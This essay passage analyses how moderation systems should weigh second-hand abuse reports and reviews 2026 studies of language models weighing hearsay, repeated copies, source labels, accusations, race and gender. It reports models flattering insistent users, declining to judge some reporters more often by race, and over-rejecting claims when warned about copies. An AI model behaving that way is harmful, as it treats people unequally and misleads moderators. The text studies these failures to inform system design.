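Maya's account adds another step. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, derive the value of a relayed report for an experiment in which a model hears about the colour of a hidden chip from someone else. Call the probability that the witness is right *p*, and the probability that the relayer passes the account on faithfully *q*. If Leo did threaten Dan, Maya can end up reporting a threat by two routes. Either Dan gets it right and Maya repeats it faithfully (*pq*), or Dan gets it wrong and Maya garbles his account back into the truth ((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). If Leo did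 not threaten Dan, the two routes are Dan's mistake faithfully repeated and Dan's correct account garbled. Dividing the first total by the second and simplifying gives the likelihood ratio:

((1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)) ÷ (*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1))

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. This raises the odds from 1:9 to roughly 1:3.2, a probability of 24%. If Maya told another friend and that friend filed the report, with the same 0.8 chance of relaying the account faithfully, the probability would drop to 17%.

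At *q* = 1, Maya's report carries as much weight as Dan's own. At *q* = 0.5, she is wrong half the time, so the ratio is 1 and her report doesn't change the probability. A moderator who rejects all second-hand reports is treating every relayer as if *q* were 0.5. Even if Dan never made mistakes, the ratio could not exceed *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), which is 4 here, so Maya's report could raise the probability to at most 31%.

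The result depends heavily on *q*. If Maya is faithful 60% of the time, the probability is 13%, and if she is faithful 95% of the time, it is 41%. All these inputs are made up, so a platform that uses the formula has to measure its own. Even with rough inputs, Dan's account still ranks above Maya's, and Maya's above her friend's.

The formula also gives a rough value for asking Dan. On these numbers there is a 47% chance that he would confirm the threat, which would take the probability to 50%. If he denied it, the probability would fall to about 1%. One message to Dan therefore does more than any amount of thought about Maya's prose. (Dan might also deny a real threat because he is afraid of Leo, a possibility that the simple formula leaves out.)

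### Three reports, one source

People tend to believe a claim more when they hear it from more people, but whether that is justified depends on how those people learned of it. The examples in the table use the same numbers and differ only in who is speaking.

| What reaches the platform | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 10% |
| Dan's own report | 9 | 50% |
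| Maya passes on Dan's account | 2.85 | 24% |
| A friend passes on Maya's account | 1.81 | 17% |
| Three people repost Maya's message | 2.85 | 24% |
| Three friends each pass on what Dan told them | 7.90 | 47% |
| Three friends each pass on a different witness | 23.1 | 72% |

Three reposts of Maya's message add nothing, because people would repost it whether or not it was true. Three friends who each spoke to Dan add something, because they remove most of the doubt about whether his account was relayed accurately, but Dan himself could still be wrong. Even thirty such friends would bring the probability close to 50% but not above it.

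Second-hand accounts are stronger evidence when they come from separate witnesses. If three people on the call each told a different friend, and the friends' errors are unrelated, the moderator can multiply the three likelihood ratios. The combined ratio is 23.1, which gives a probability of 72%, even though every account is second-hand. If the three witnesses had written in themselves, the probability would be about 99%.

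Accounts are independent only if one being wrong does not make the others more likely to be wrong. Even honest witnesses can fail to meet this condition. Three people on the same call can all mistake the same joke for a threat, or they can talk it over afterwards and settle on one version. The Society for Human Resource Management's *Making Credibility Determinations in HR Investigations* warns investigators that if several people remember precisely the same words months later and none of them took notes, they may have coordinated their answers.

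Even a small chance that second-hand accounts are copies makes them much weaker evidence. If there is one chance in ten that the three accounts are copies of a single one, the probability falls from 72% to 54%. At one chance in five it is 44%, below what three friends of Dan would give. Three independent errors rarely agree, while copies always do, so copying soon becomes the most likely explanation for a false story told three times. A triage system should therefore establish how many separate sources there are before it counts reports. Where it cannot establish that accounts are separate, it should treat them as one until someone checks.

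### Where real reports break the formula

The formula holds only if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. That assumption suits coloured chips, because someone who sees a blue chip has to announce some colour. With abuse reports, most people who were not threatened say nothing, and so do many who were.

Suppose, more realistically, that half of threatened people tell a friend, and that one in a hundred people who were not threatened claims a threat. Dan's claim then has a likelihood ratio of 50. Suppose also that Maya reports half of the complaints her friends bring her, and that when no one has complained, she still reports a complaint one time in a hundred. Her report then has a ratio of 17. If she never invented or misunderstood a complaint, the ratio would stay at 50 however many real complaints she failed to pass on, so inventing and misunderstanding are the errors for a platform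 to measure. The base rate also changes, to the share of all calls that contain a threat, which must be far below 10%.

Using a base rate can also mean counting the same evidence twice. If a platform checks its old second-hand reports and finds that 24% were true, then 24% is already the estimate for a typical report like Maya's. Multiplying it by 2.85 would count her word a second time.

Whether someone made a threat is also rarely a yes-or-no matter. Each person who retells the story can make it worse, partly because a shocking version is more worth retelling. Dan may have said that Leo was "really aggressive" and Maya may have turned that into a threat, each believing they were being accurate. The formula doesn't account for such changes, which is a good reason to ask every second-hand reporter for the words the witness used.

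### Private victims and public rumours

People who agree on all of this still disagree about how heavily to discount such accounts. One side points out that abusers often choose moments without witnesses or recordings, so requiring corroboration rewards them for doing so. In some American states, a court could not convict someone of rape on the victim's word alone, and New York dropped its version of this rule only in the 1970s. Strict procedure can also drive people away before anyone weighs their evidence. In the 2021 case, the judge accepted that the cross-examination provisions had made student victims hesitant to continue with complaints.

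The other side worries about people like Leo, who may have done nothing. If Leo did not threaten Dan, he has no recording to prove it, and a platform that acts on second-hand accounts lets anyone with two willing friends get him punished. *Crucial due process rights restored for America's college students*, from FIRE, a free-speech group that also campaigns for accused students, argues on procedural grounds that the 2024 Title IX rule removed protections for the accused and so made colleges more likely to reach unreliable conclusions.

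Distinguishing missing evidence from contrary evidence resolves some of this disagreement. The lack of a recording should lower belief in Maya's report only if a real threat would probably have been recorded. A platform that never records calls will have no recording whether or not the threat happened, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. A gap in the call log is different, because a call on the platform would almost certainly appear there. Many complaints about strict rules are that they count missing evidence against a report even when a true report would not have produced that evidence. In the example, Dan's word alone raised the probability from 10% to 50%, which is a large effect for an uncorroborated claim.

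At a probability of 50% or 24%, some reports are true and some are false, and a platform cannot tell from Maya's message which kind hers is. The right response to a given probability depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The platform should base the discount on how accounts go wrong, not on the outcome it prefers.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines testimonial injustice as the wrong done when a listener gives a speaker less belief than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* whose truthful testimony an all-white jury refuses to believe. Robinson is the accused, so the idea applies to the reported person as much as to the reporter. Fricker argues that listeners should train themselves to give a speaker more credit when they suspect prejudice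 in their own judgment.

Discounting Maya's report because she was not on the call isn't testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, since anyone in her position would get the same discount. But several replies to Fricker weaken this defence. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that institutions can produce the injustice without any prejudiced listener if they rely on signs of credibility that some groups have less chance to acquire. Recordings and friends who were in the room are both such signs. Kristie Dotson argued in 2011 that speakers cut their testimony short when they expect the audience not to take it in. A platform known for ignoring unrecorded abuse would then receive few reports of it, and its staff might conclude that such abuse is rare.

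José Medina, also in 2011, objected that Fricker paid too little attention to people who get more belief than they deserve. Credibility is partly comparative, so if the moderator believes Leo by default because he is a popular streamer, Dan is at a disadvantage. Benjamin Sherman (2016) doubted that Fricker's remedy, the habit of self-correction, can work, because people's own judgments of who is credible generally seem right to them. If they add credit by feel, they may add too much or too little without being able to notice.

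Sherman's doubt is hard for a single moderator to answer, but a platform can write to every witness named in a second-hand report and measure how often their replies match what the reporter passed on. After a few thousand replies, it could replace the invented 0.8 with a measured value and check whether its moderators had discounted some groups of reporters more than the replies justified. The count would still omit witnesses who never reply, and they may well include the most frightened.

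## How language models weigh hearsay, repetition and source reliability

A platform can measure how accurately reporters pass on a friend's story and use the results to decide how much to discount second-hand accounts. If it instead asks a language model how likely it is that Leo threatened Dan, the model applies its own discount, which nobody chose and which isn't visible in the answer. Several experiments from 2026 measured that discount by changing one feature of the evidence at a time, such as who reported a fact or how often. The experiments used photo captions, invented people and a party game, not abuse reports, so their results are a better guide to the kinds of mistake to expect than to how often a triage system would make them.

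### "You learned" and "someone said"

The simplest test changes only the words that introduce a piece of information. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, paired each of 240 short descriptions of photographs with a statement that might be true of the scene and asked a model to estimate how likely the statement was. In separate conversations, the model made this estimate after also reading a sentence that a human had written to make the statement more or less likely. That sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

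Jhang tested 15 set-ups, some of them the same model run in two ways, ranging from models small enough for a home computer to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models had "learned" the sentence, their estimates moved in the intended direction by an average of 16 to 29 points out of 100. With "someone said", the movement was smaller in 13 set-ups, but only by 2 to 9 points. Jhang could not establish any difference for the other two, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model.

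In those 13 set-ups, relaying an account as hearsay reduced its effect by between 11% and 37%. In the invented example of Maya and Dan, the relay reduced the effect of Dan's account by nearly two thirds (14 points instead of 40). Models may therefore discount hearsay too little, but Jhang does not claim this. Nobody measured how much people would change their judgments on the same items, and the right discount depends on who "someone" is.

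Part of the shrinkage comes from estimates that moved the wrong way. With "someone said", the share of estimates that went against the intended direction rose from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.3% to 22.1% for the small model OLMo-2. One item described college football players in a game, with an extra sentence stating that all the players were ten years old. A Gemma model from Google lowered its estimate for the paired statement from 80% to 0% when the extra sentence was presented as something learned, but raised it to 100% when it was presented as something someone said.

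Jhang suggests that people often say "someone said" when they doubt the claim, and that models may have learned to read the phrase that way. A model with this habit could give Maya's report less weight because it includes "Dan told me". Naming a friend probably signals less doubt than saying "someone", but Jhang tested only "someone said".

Models may also discount hearsay differently for accusations and denials. In GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay that supported a statement lost 10% of its force, while hearsay that undermined one lost a third. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its low reasoning setting) leaned the same way, but OLMo-2 leaned the other way. If the pattern carried over to triage, a model would discount "someone said Leo was joking" more than "someone said Leo threatened Dan." Jhang noticed the pattern after seeing the results and did not test it, so it is only a reason for a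 platform to check its own model.

These items only slightly resemble an abuse report. Nobody in a photo caption has a motive to lie, and the hearsay is a clue about something else, whereas in Maya's report it is the allegation itself.

### Probabilities near 0 and 100

If a platform acts on reports above a fixed probability, its decisions depend on the probability the model outputs. When Jhang asked for a single probability, 14% to 42% of answers across the seven set-ups with published rates were at most 5% or at least 95%.

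If a model already gives Maya's report 97%, Dan's own confirmation can add at most three points. Moving from 97% to 99.5% multiplies the odds by six, but to a moderator it looks like rounding. The small models that Jhang ran locally also did not change their estimates after 16% to 29% of the extra sentences, possibly because they tend to give a few round figures. When asked the same question twice, those models gave answers that differed by 8 to 10 points on average, compared with about 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A ten-point gap between a small model's estimates for two reports may therefore be noise.

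One remedy for extreme answers is to ask the model for five weighted estimates and average them. This reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 set-ups, for example from 30% to 4% in Qwen3-8B and from 39% to 23% in Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort. But it also made Qwen3-8B 43% less responsive to the evidence, and OLMo-2 68% less responsive. The larger commercial models lost less than four points of responsiveness, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no measurable loss.

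A model can therefore produce fewer extreme numbers just by reacting less to everything. Jhang's items have no true probabilities, so they cannot show whether either method is well calibrated. Testing that requires cases with known outcomes, to check whether, for example, about 90% of the claims a model rates at 90% are true.

### Naming the better source and relying on it

A model can identify the more reliable source and still fail to use that information when choosing between reports. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested the two abilities separately in 13 models, using 500 fictional scenarios about matters such as where an item was or who had custody of it. In the central test, two observers gave opposite reports. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The model named the observer with the better record in one conversation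 and chose between the reports in another. The researchers then swapped the two records, without changing anything else, and measured how far the model's choices followed the swap.

An observer who is right half the time on a two-way question is no more accurate than a coin flip. If nothing else separates the reports, a sensible judge would always side with the other observer, so the swap should change the choice every time, an effect of 100 points.

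Zhang and colleagues also varied how many separate sources supported a claim. They first had one speaker repeat a report, then had a second speaker repeat it from the same record, and finally gave the second speaker a separate record. Speakers in these scenarios relay records faithfully, so the first two changes add no evidence and only the last should affect the models' choices. The table gives results for five models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All columns after the first show changes in the models' choices, in percentage points.

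| Model | Names the better record | Records swapped | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same origin | Second speaker, separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

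All five models nearly always named the better observer, but they ranged from ignoring that knowledge to using it fully. No model did well throughout. GPT-5.4 handled independence best but almost ignored past accuracy. GPT-6 Sol followed past accuracy perfectly, but mere repetition shifted its choices by 23 points. In another set of scenarios, which varied past accuracy, evidence quality and independence together, GPT-6 Sol gave independence almost no weight (0.7 points), while GPT-5.4 still gave it a great deal (70.2 points). A model can therefore do well with one arrangement of the evidence and poorly with another, even within the same benchmark.

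When both observers had been right seven times in eight, GPT-5.4 recognised the tie in only 4.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 31.7%. If two users in a dispute have equally clean records, those records give a model no reason to favour either one. Some models also responded strongly to the order of the text. Qwen3.5-27B leaned 44 points towards whichever report came last, and InternVL3.5-14B leaned 39 points towards whichever came first. A prompt that always puts the complaint before the reply could therefore favour one side in every case.

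These scenarios are closer to triage than captions are, because the sources conflict and the origin of each claim matters. They are also much tidier than real triage, where few reporters have eight verified earlier reports, and the observers in the scenarios gain nothing by lying.

When a source has no track record, a model may judge it by its type. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. Each table named a source. The models tended to favour government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

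Schuster and colleagues invented every agency and newspaper, so the label alone produced the effect. A reporter can just as easily put "according to the police" above a made-up paragraph.

Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably show which ones it will favor. In 195 comparisons, Schuster and colleagues also asked models directly which kind of source they preferred, without showing them conflicting tables. In 38 of these, the model clearly preferred one kind of source when asked and the other kind when it chose between tables.

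### Prompts that change the weighting

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models use what they knew, without adding new evidence. They ran three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios under several conditions. One restated the relevant facts in prose, another listed them in a ledger organised by source, and a third added a fixed rule for weighing evidence to the ledger. A control condition added irrelevant text of the same length to measure the effect of length alone.

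Restating the facts raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Presenting the facts as a ledger made no reliable further difference. Adding the rule raised the effect to 64.4 and 65.0 points, respectively.

The evidence record is a similar ledger, so a model that reads it may still give the sources too little weight unless the instructions state how to weigh them. The tested ledger did help with independence, raising both models' response to a separate origin by about 10 points compared with the prose version.

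Adding irrelevant text cut the effect of presentation order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points, and restating the facts cut it further, to 6.6 points. Such tests need a control, because without the irrelevant-text condition a designer might have credited the whole improvement to the ledger.

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the three models, did not respond to past accuracy under any condition, even with the rule, although the rule increased its response to independent origins from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The larger models also stayed well short of 100. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so other model families might respond more or less strongly.

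When a trusted record settled the disputed fact, all three models answered correctly every time, under every condition. The difficulty arises only when the evidence conflicts and nobody can settle it, which is normal for a report like Maya's.

### Copies that pass for confirmation

People who organise mass reports hope that repetition will be taken as corroboration, and some models do treat it that way. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge claims about invented people, such as their city of birth. The models saw between one and ten news reports from invented outlets and answered "true" or "false". Since the people did not exist, the models could judge only from the reports, and they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates.

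Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Others included a table that gave the outlet and original source of each report, without instructions for using it. The table below shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints and the note | Three reprints and the table of origins |
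|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated the reprints as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to either. The note had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model had already accepted 93% of the claims on a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

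Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Being told that three reports were really one should have returned it to its rate for a single report, about 64%. Instead it rejected every claim, including the true ones. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources. When they also allowed the answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note. A triage prompt that offers only "credible" and "not credible" could therefore lead a model to dismiss reports it would otherwise mark "unsure".

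Llama 3.2 seems more likely to accept a repeated claim when the copies come from different sources. It accepted 71% of the false claims when three copies of a claim came from three outlets, and none when all three came from one. Someone with three accounts could exploit this by filing the same complaint from each.

Removing copies before the model sees them worked better than explaining the copying to the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, used software to group articles that copied one another, and showed the model one report from each group. With this filter, phi4 accepted 9% of copied false claims, down from between 57% and 67%, and Llama 3.2 accepted 7%, down from about 60%. The models also accepted fewer true claims, with a drop of 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

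The filter can only remove copies it recognises. Software that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but missed every article that a language model had rewritten. Even at a 92% success rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 57%. Each missed copy looks like a new source, so organisers gain by sending more.

A second method compares the names, dates and figures in two articles, assuming that independent reporting adds new ones. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of the cases where two real articles drew on the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Three friends who each retell Dan's story would also add details. Asking everyone who files a report "Who told you?" could reveal a shared source that no comparison of texts would find. No method in the experiment caught people who agree on a false story without copying one another.

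Schuster and colleagues found a related weakness in their 13 models. They showed each model the same table from one social media user twice, alongside a single conflicting table from a government agency. All the models shifted towards the repeated table, by 30 points on average. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two different users, and so had a real second supporter, the shift was only 6 points.

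Prompting the models to assess credibility and ignore mere repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences between sources. Further training worked better. Combined with a credibility prompt, it reduced the repetition effect in a small Gemma model by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference.

The results suggest listing each claim once, with all its supporters beside it. That format prevents repetition from making a claim seem better supported than it is, but a model may then overlook supporters who are independent. Software can count the separate origins of each claim and add the number to the record so the model does not have to work it out.

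The reprint experiment is the closest of these set-ups to coordinated reporting, but it used short, news-style factual claims, and the models that judged them are small or at least a generation behind current ones.

### Accusers, and reporters who insist

People who accuse someone often have a stake in the story, unlike news outlets in an experiment. In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves, and the others, the villagers, try to identify them by talking. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had language models play 200 seven-player games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They tested 40 configurations of open-weight models. Each model read a game from a villager's position and rated the accuser and the accused on a scale from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading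 the message, it stated how far each rating should move.

When a model already trusted the accuser, an accusation moved its rating of the accused by 0.94 if the accuser was an honest villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. This similarity is not in itself a mistake, because a wolf the model trusts has not revealed itself, and its accusation reads much like an honest one.

The effect on the accuser is harder to defend. On average, a direct accusation made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.51 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.34 if a wolf. Saying outright that someone was a wolf also moved the rating of the accused at least twice as far as voicing a suspicion did, though a liar can make a blunt claim as easily as a cautious one.

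Models with at least 30 billion parameters were better at discounting accusations from sources they distrusted. After an accusation from a wolf they already suspected, these models became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.47). Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer still became more suspicious of the accused.

A triage model with the same tendency would favor whoever files first. If Leo did threaten Dan, he could report Dan for harassment that evening, and Dan's later complaint might look like retaliation. A user could also build trust with many small accurate reports, then use that trust to get a serious false one accepted.

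In Werewolf, unlike in triage, every player knows that liars are present and that accusing people is part of the game. Yang and colleagues did not test closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They showed each model its own earlier rating, which may have kept its answers close to that rating.

Reporters can also press a model for the answer they want. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model puts a user's approval ahead of accuracy. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) lists stated opinions, emotional tone and pushback among the triggers. The mistake is to update on insistence as if it were evidence. If Maya writes back "I know he did it", the model's probability estimate should hardly change, because she would probably write the same whether or not Dan's story was accurate. Yang and colleagues cite a related finding by Bajaj and Tiganj that models were more likely to accept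 claims from sources that called themselves experts, even when the claims were wrong.

Sycophancy is a greater risk when the same model chats with the reporter and rates the report, a design that chat-based intake makes easy to build. Giving these tasks to separate models, which also guards against prompt injection, helps because reporters can add facts to the record but cannot argue with the rating model, which sees only that record.

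### Recognising hearsay in the legal sense

A model can identify hearsay correctly and still give it the wrong weight. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, includes 94 questions that ask whether a piece of evidence is hearsay under the American courtroom definition. In one, Arthur told Bill in English that Mary robbed a bank, and a lawyer offers the statement to prove that Arthur knew English. The statement is not hearsay, whether or not Arthur was telling the truth about Mary. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a model can judge how much to believe a speaker.

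Sadowski and Chudziak's method, in which a model picks out the facts and software applies the legal rule, suits this task because the rule decides every case. They also tried it on diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms that fit several illnesses, where no rule decides the answer. It scored 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is best. A model shown a few worked examples scored 0.979.

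Deciding whether Maya's report is second-hand resembles the legal task, but deciding how likely the threat is resembles the diagnosis, because true and false stories can produce the same report at different rates. Code can do this weighing only if it uses measured rates. A rule such as "if second-hand, then unreliable" would fail as the diagnostic rules did.

Even on the legal task, models are less reliable than a single score suggests. Kim and colleagues expanded the 94 questions into 5,638 yes-or-no versions. Some suggested the right answer, some suggested a wrong one, and some used a negative form such as "This is not hearsay, correct?". They tested nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Across the hearsay questions and similar ones on other legal topics, finance and medicine, the models answered 52% to 61% of the versions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. No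 model got every version of any question right, but this is a strict standard because each question had more than 50 versions. Stronger models might do better.

A prompt can push a model toward an answer by naming it. On the multiple-choice questions, which did not include hearsay, the models scored 55% to 62% when the wording was neutral, 70% to 90% when the question named the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. "Is this a credible threat?" also names an answer. Asking a model to choose from a list that includes "the evidence does not settle it" avoids suggesting a verdict.

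### Design choices for a triage system

Models identify sources more reliably than they weigh them, so a platform can have the model record who told whom, then use software to count the separate origins and apply a discount that the platform has measured. If the model must do the weighing, its instructions should state the rule for weighing sources, show each origin once and allow an answer of "unsure".

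Platforms can also borrow the researchers' main technique of changing one feature and checking whether the answer changes. A tester can take old reports and replace "I heard him say" with "Dan told me he said", which should lower the rating. Adding three copies or putting the reply before the complaint should not change it. A platform can run these tests without knowing what really happened, so it can test thousands of reports for little more than the cost of computing. It should repeat the tests with every new model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol come from the same company, yet swapping two sources' records had an effect of 6 points in one and 100 in the other.

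None of the seven experiments used real abuse reports, so they do not show how models treat a frightened or rambling writer, a reporter with a grudge, or an accused person who responds. None tested low base rates either, and in the experiment on sources, one of two conflicting reports had to be right. A model that compares two accounts sensibly might still start with far too high a probability that a single accusation is true.

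Tests that change one feature of a report show whether a model reacts to the right things, but not whether its final number is correct. To check the number, a platform needs reports whose truth it later learned. A model that does well on those may still do badly on reports about unrecorded calls.

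## Whose accounts models believe, and other measured bias

Changing one feature of a report can also show whether a model treats people differently when their evidence is identical. Arnold and colleagues, who derived the formula for relayed accounts, tested this in a game with two urns. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and the model has to work out which urn a chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, which the model can't check. The model then rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. The right answer is 0.8, which the prompt does not reveal. An answer of 0.5 means the model treats the report as giving no information about the chip's colour.

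Only the description of the participant changed. The 22 descriptions included "another participant", someone left-handed, a Black participant and a white female professor. Arnold and colleagues tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including some models at both low and high reasoning effort. Each configuration played 660 games in English, for a total of 6,600.

### Declining to judge a reporter

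The models often answered exactly 0.5 and almost never anything between 0.5 and 0.6. They seem to decline to judge some reporters rather than trust them slightly less. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller OpenAI model, declined 46% of the time when the prompt called the reporter Black and 9% when it called the reporter white. The table gives the results for nine configurations, and each rate is based on 150 games.

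| Configuration | Declined, Black / white | Trust when judged, Black / white | Average trust, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30% / 33% | 1.00 / 1.00 | +0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.01 |
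| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% / 13% | 0.79 / 0.77 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% / 0% | 0.92 / 0.89 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.05 |

Most models other than the one with the widest gap showed a small gap or a reversed one. Terra declined white reporters more often, Haiku declined about three-quarters of all reporters, and Opus never declined. In the tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked the prompt in 66% of games with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one, before the model could answer.

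An audit that leaves out refusals would wrongly suggest that Luna favors Black reporters, because Luna trusted them slightly more than white reporters when it judged them. Counting every refusal as 0.5 and comparing average trust is better, but it still understates the problem. Each refusal lowers a reporter's score by the difference between the trust they would have received and 0.5, so the average loss is the refusal rate times that difference. At high effort, the loss is 0.46 × 0.35, or about 0.16, for Black reporters and 0.09 × 0.31, or about 0.03, for white reporters. The 0.04 of extra trust that Luna gives Black reporters when it judges them hides part of this gap. For male professors, the two effects canceled out. Luna declined to judge the Black professor 27% of the time and the white professor 10%, yet both received an average trust of 0.77.

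Models often justified an answer of 0.5 by writing that they had no track record for the participant. That reason would be defensible if applied equally to everyone, but Luna gave it far more often for some descriptions than others, and Opus gave it for a white participant and then answered 0.9. Arnold and colleagues think the cause is training against discrimination, which teaches models to avoid judging people by race. Some models respond by not judging the person at all. If so, correcting for prejudice can produce testimonial injustice.

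Whether a model names race in its explanations also seems to depend more on the word for a group than on the group itself. In English, Luna named race in 65% of its explanations for declining Black participants. In Spanish, none of its explanations mentioned "negro", but 70% mentioned "afrodescendiente", which refers to the same people.

### Warnings made the gap wider

A platform that found such a gap would probably try to fix it with an instruction. Arnold and colleagues tried two on Luna at low effort. When they warned the model, "Their reports are not always accurate", its trust in the reporters it did judge fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share it declined to judge rose from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white reporters, which widened the gap from 21 points to 35. When they told the model to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined to judge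 between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters with no description.

The researchers had more success when they let the model learn whether the reports were true. The same participant reported a new chip in each of twelve rounds, and the model scored 1 minus the squared difference between its stated reliability and the truth (1 for a true report, 0 for a false one). An answer of 0.5 always scores 0.75. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the report is true and 0.36 if it is false, which averages 0.84 for a participant who tells the truth 80% of the time. The scoring therefore rewards an accurate estimate over a refusal.

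Scoring alone did not help Luna, which declined 97% to 100% of reporters in the first round without feedback and whose trust stayed at 0.5 throughout. When the game also showed whether each report had been true, Luna's trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76, equally for Black and white reporters. By the last rounds, the racial gap was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Opus reached that level after initially trusting the Black reporter more.

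Triage offers much less feedback than a game with chips. Few people file twelve reports, and the platform seldom learns what happened on an unrecorded call. The platform could still give the model measured rates, such as how often named witnesses confirm second-hand reports, though Arnold and colleagues did not test pooled records of this kind. A simpler precaution is to keep race, gender and occupation out of the step that rates the evidence unless the allegation depends on them.

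### Women and men as victims and as accused

Gender often can't be left out of a report because the pronouns reveal it. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, collected 475 Reddit posts by people describing trouble with a partner. They rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female writer and partner, and asked four models whether each version described partner violence. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

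| Model | Woman accuses man | Man accuses woman | Man accuses man | Woman accuses woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| OpenAI's model | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% |

In mixed couples, all four models recognised violence 0.5 to 4 percentage points less often when the victim was a man. Llama 4 also classified the partner as intending to exert power and control in 21.7% of posts by men about women, and in 31.9% of the same posts with the genders swapped. Prama and colleagues conclude that men in mixed relationships may need stronger evidence before a model recognises them as victims.

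Their figures suggest that the gender of the accused matters at least as much as the gender of the writer. Grok's rate was about 20% when the partner was a man and about 16% when the partner was a woman, regardless of the writer's gender. Nobody established which posts really described violence, so the lower rate could be the more accurate one. Gemini's results for the two same-sex versions are also identical in all ten categories, which looks like an error.

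*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a much larger experiment, which used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. This experiment also used four versions of each post. Making the writer a woman cut the odds that a model blamed the writer by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, the writer refuses to move near a partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused the writer when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed the writer when the partner was a girlfriend.

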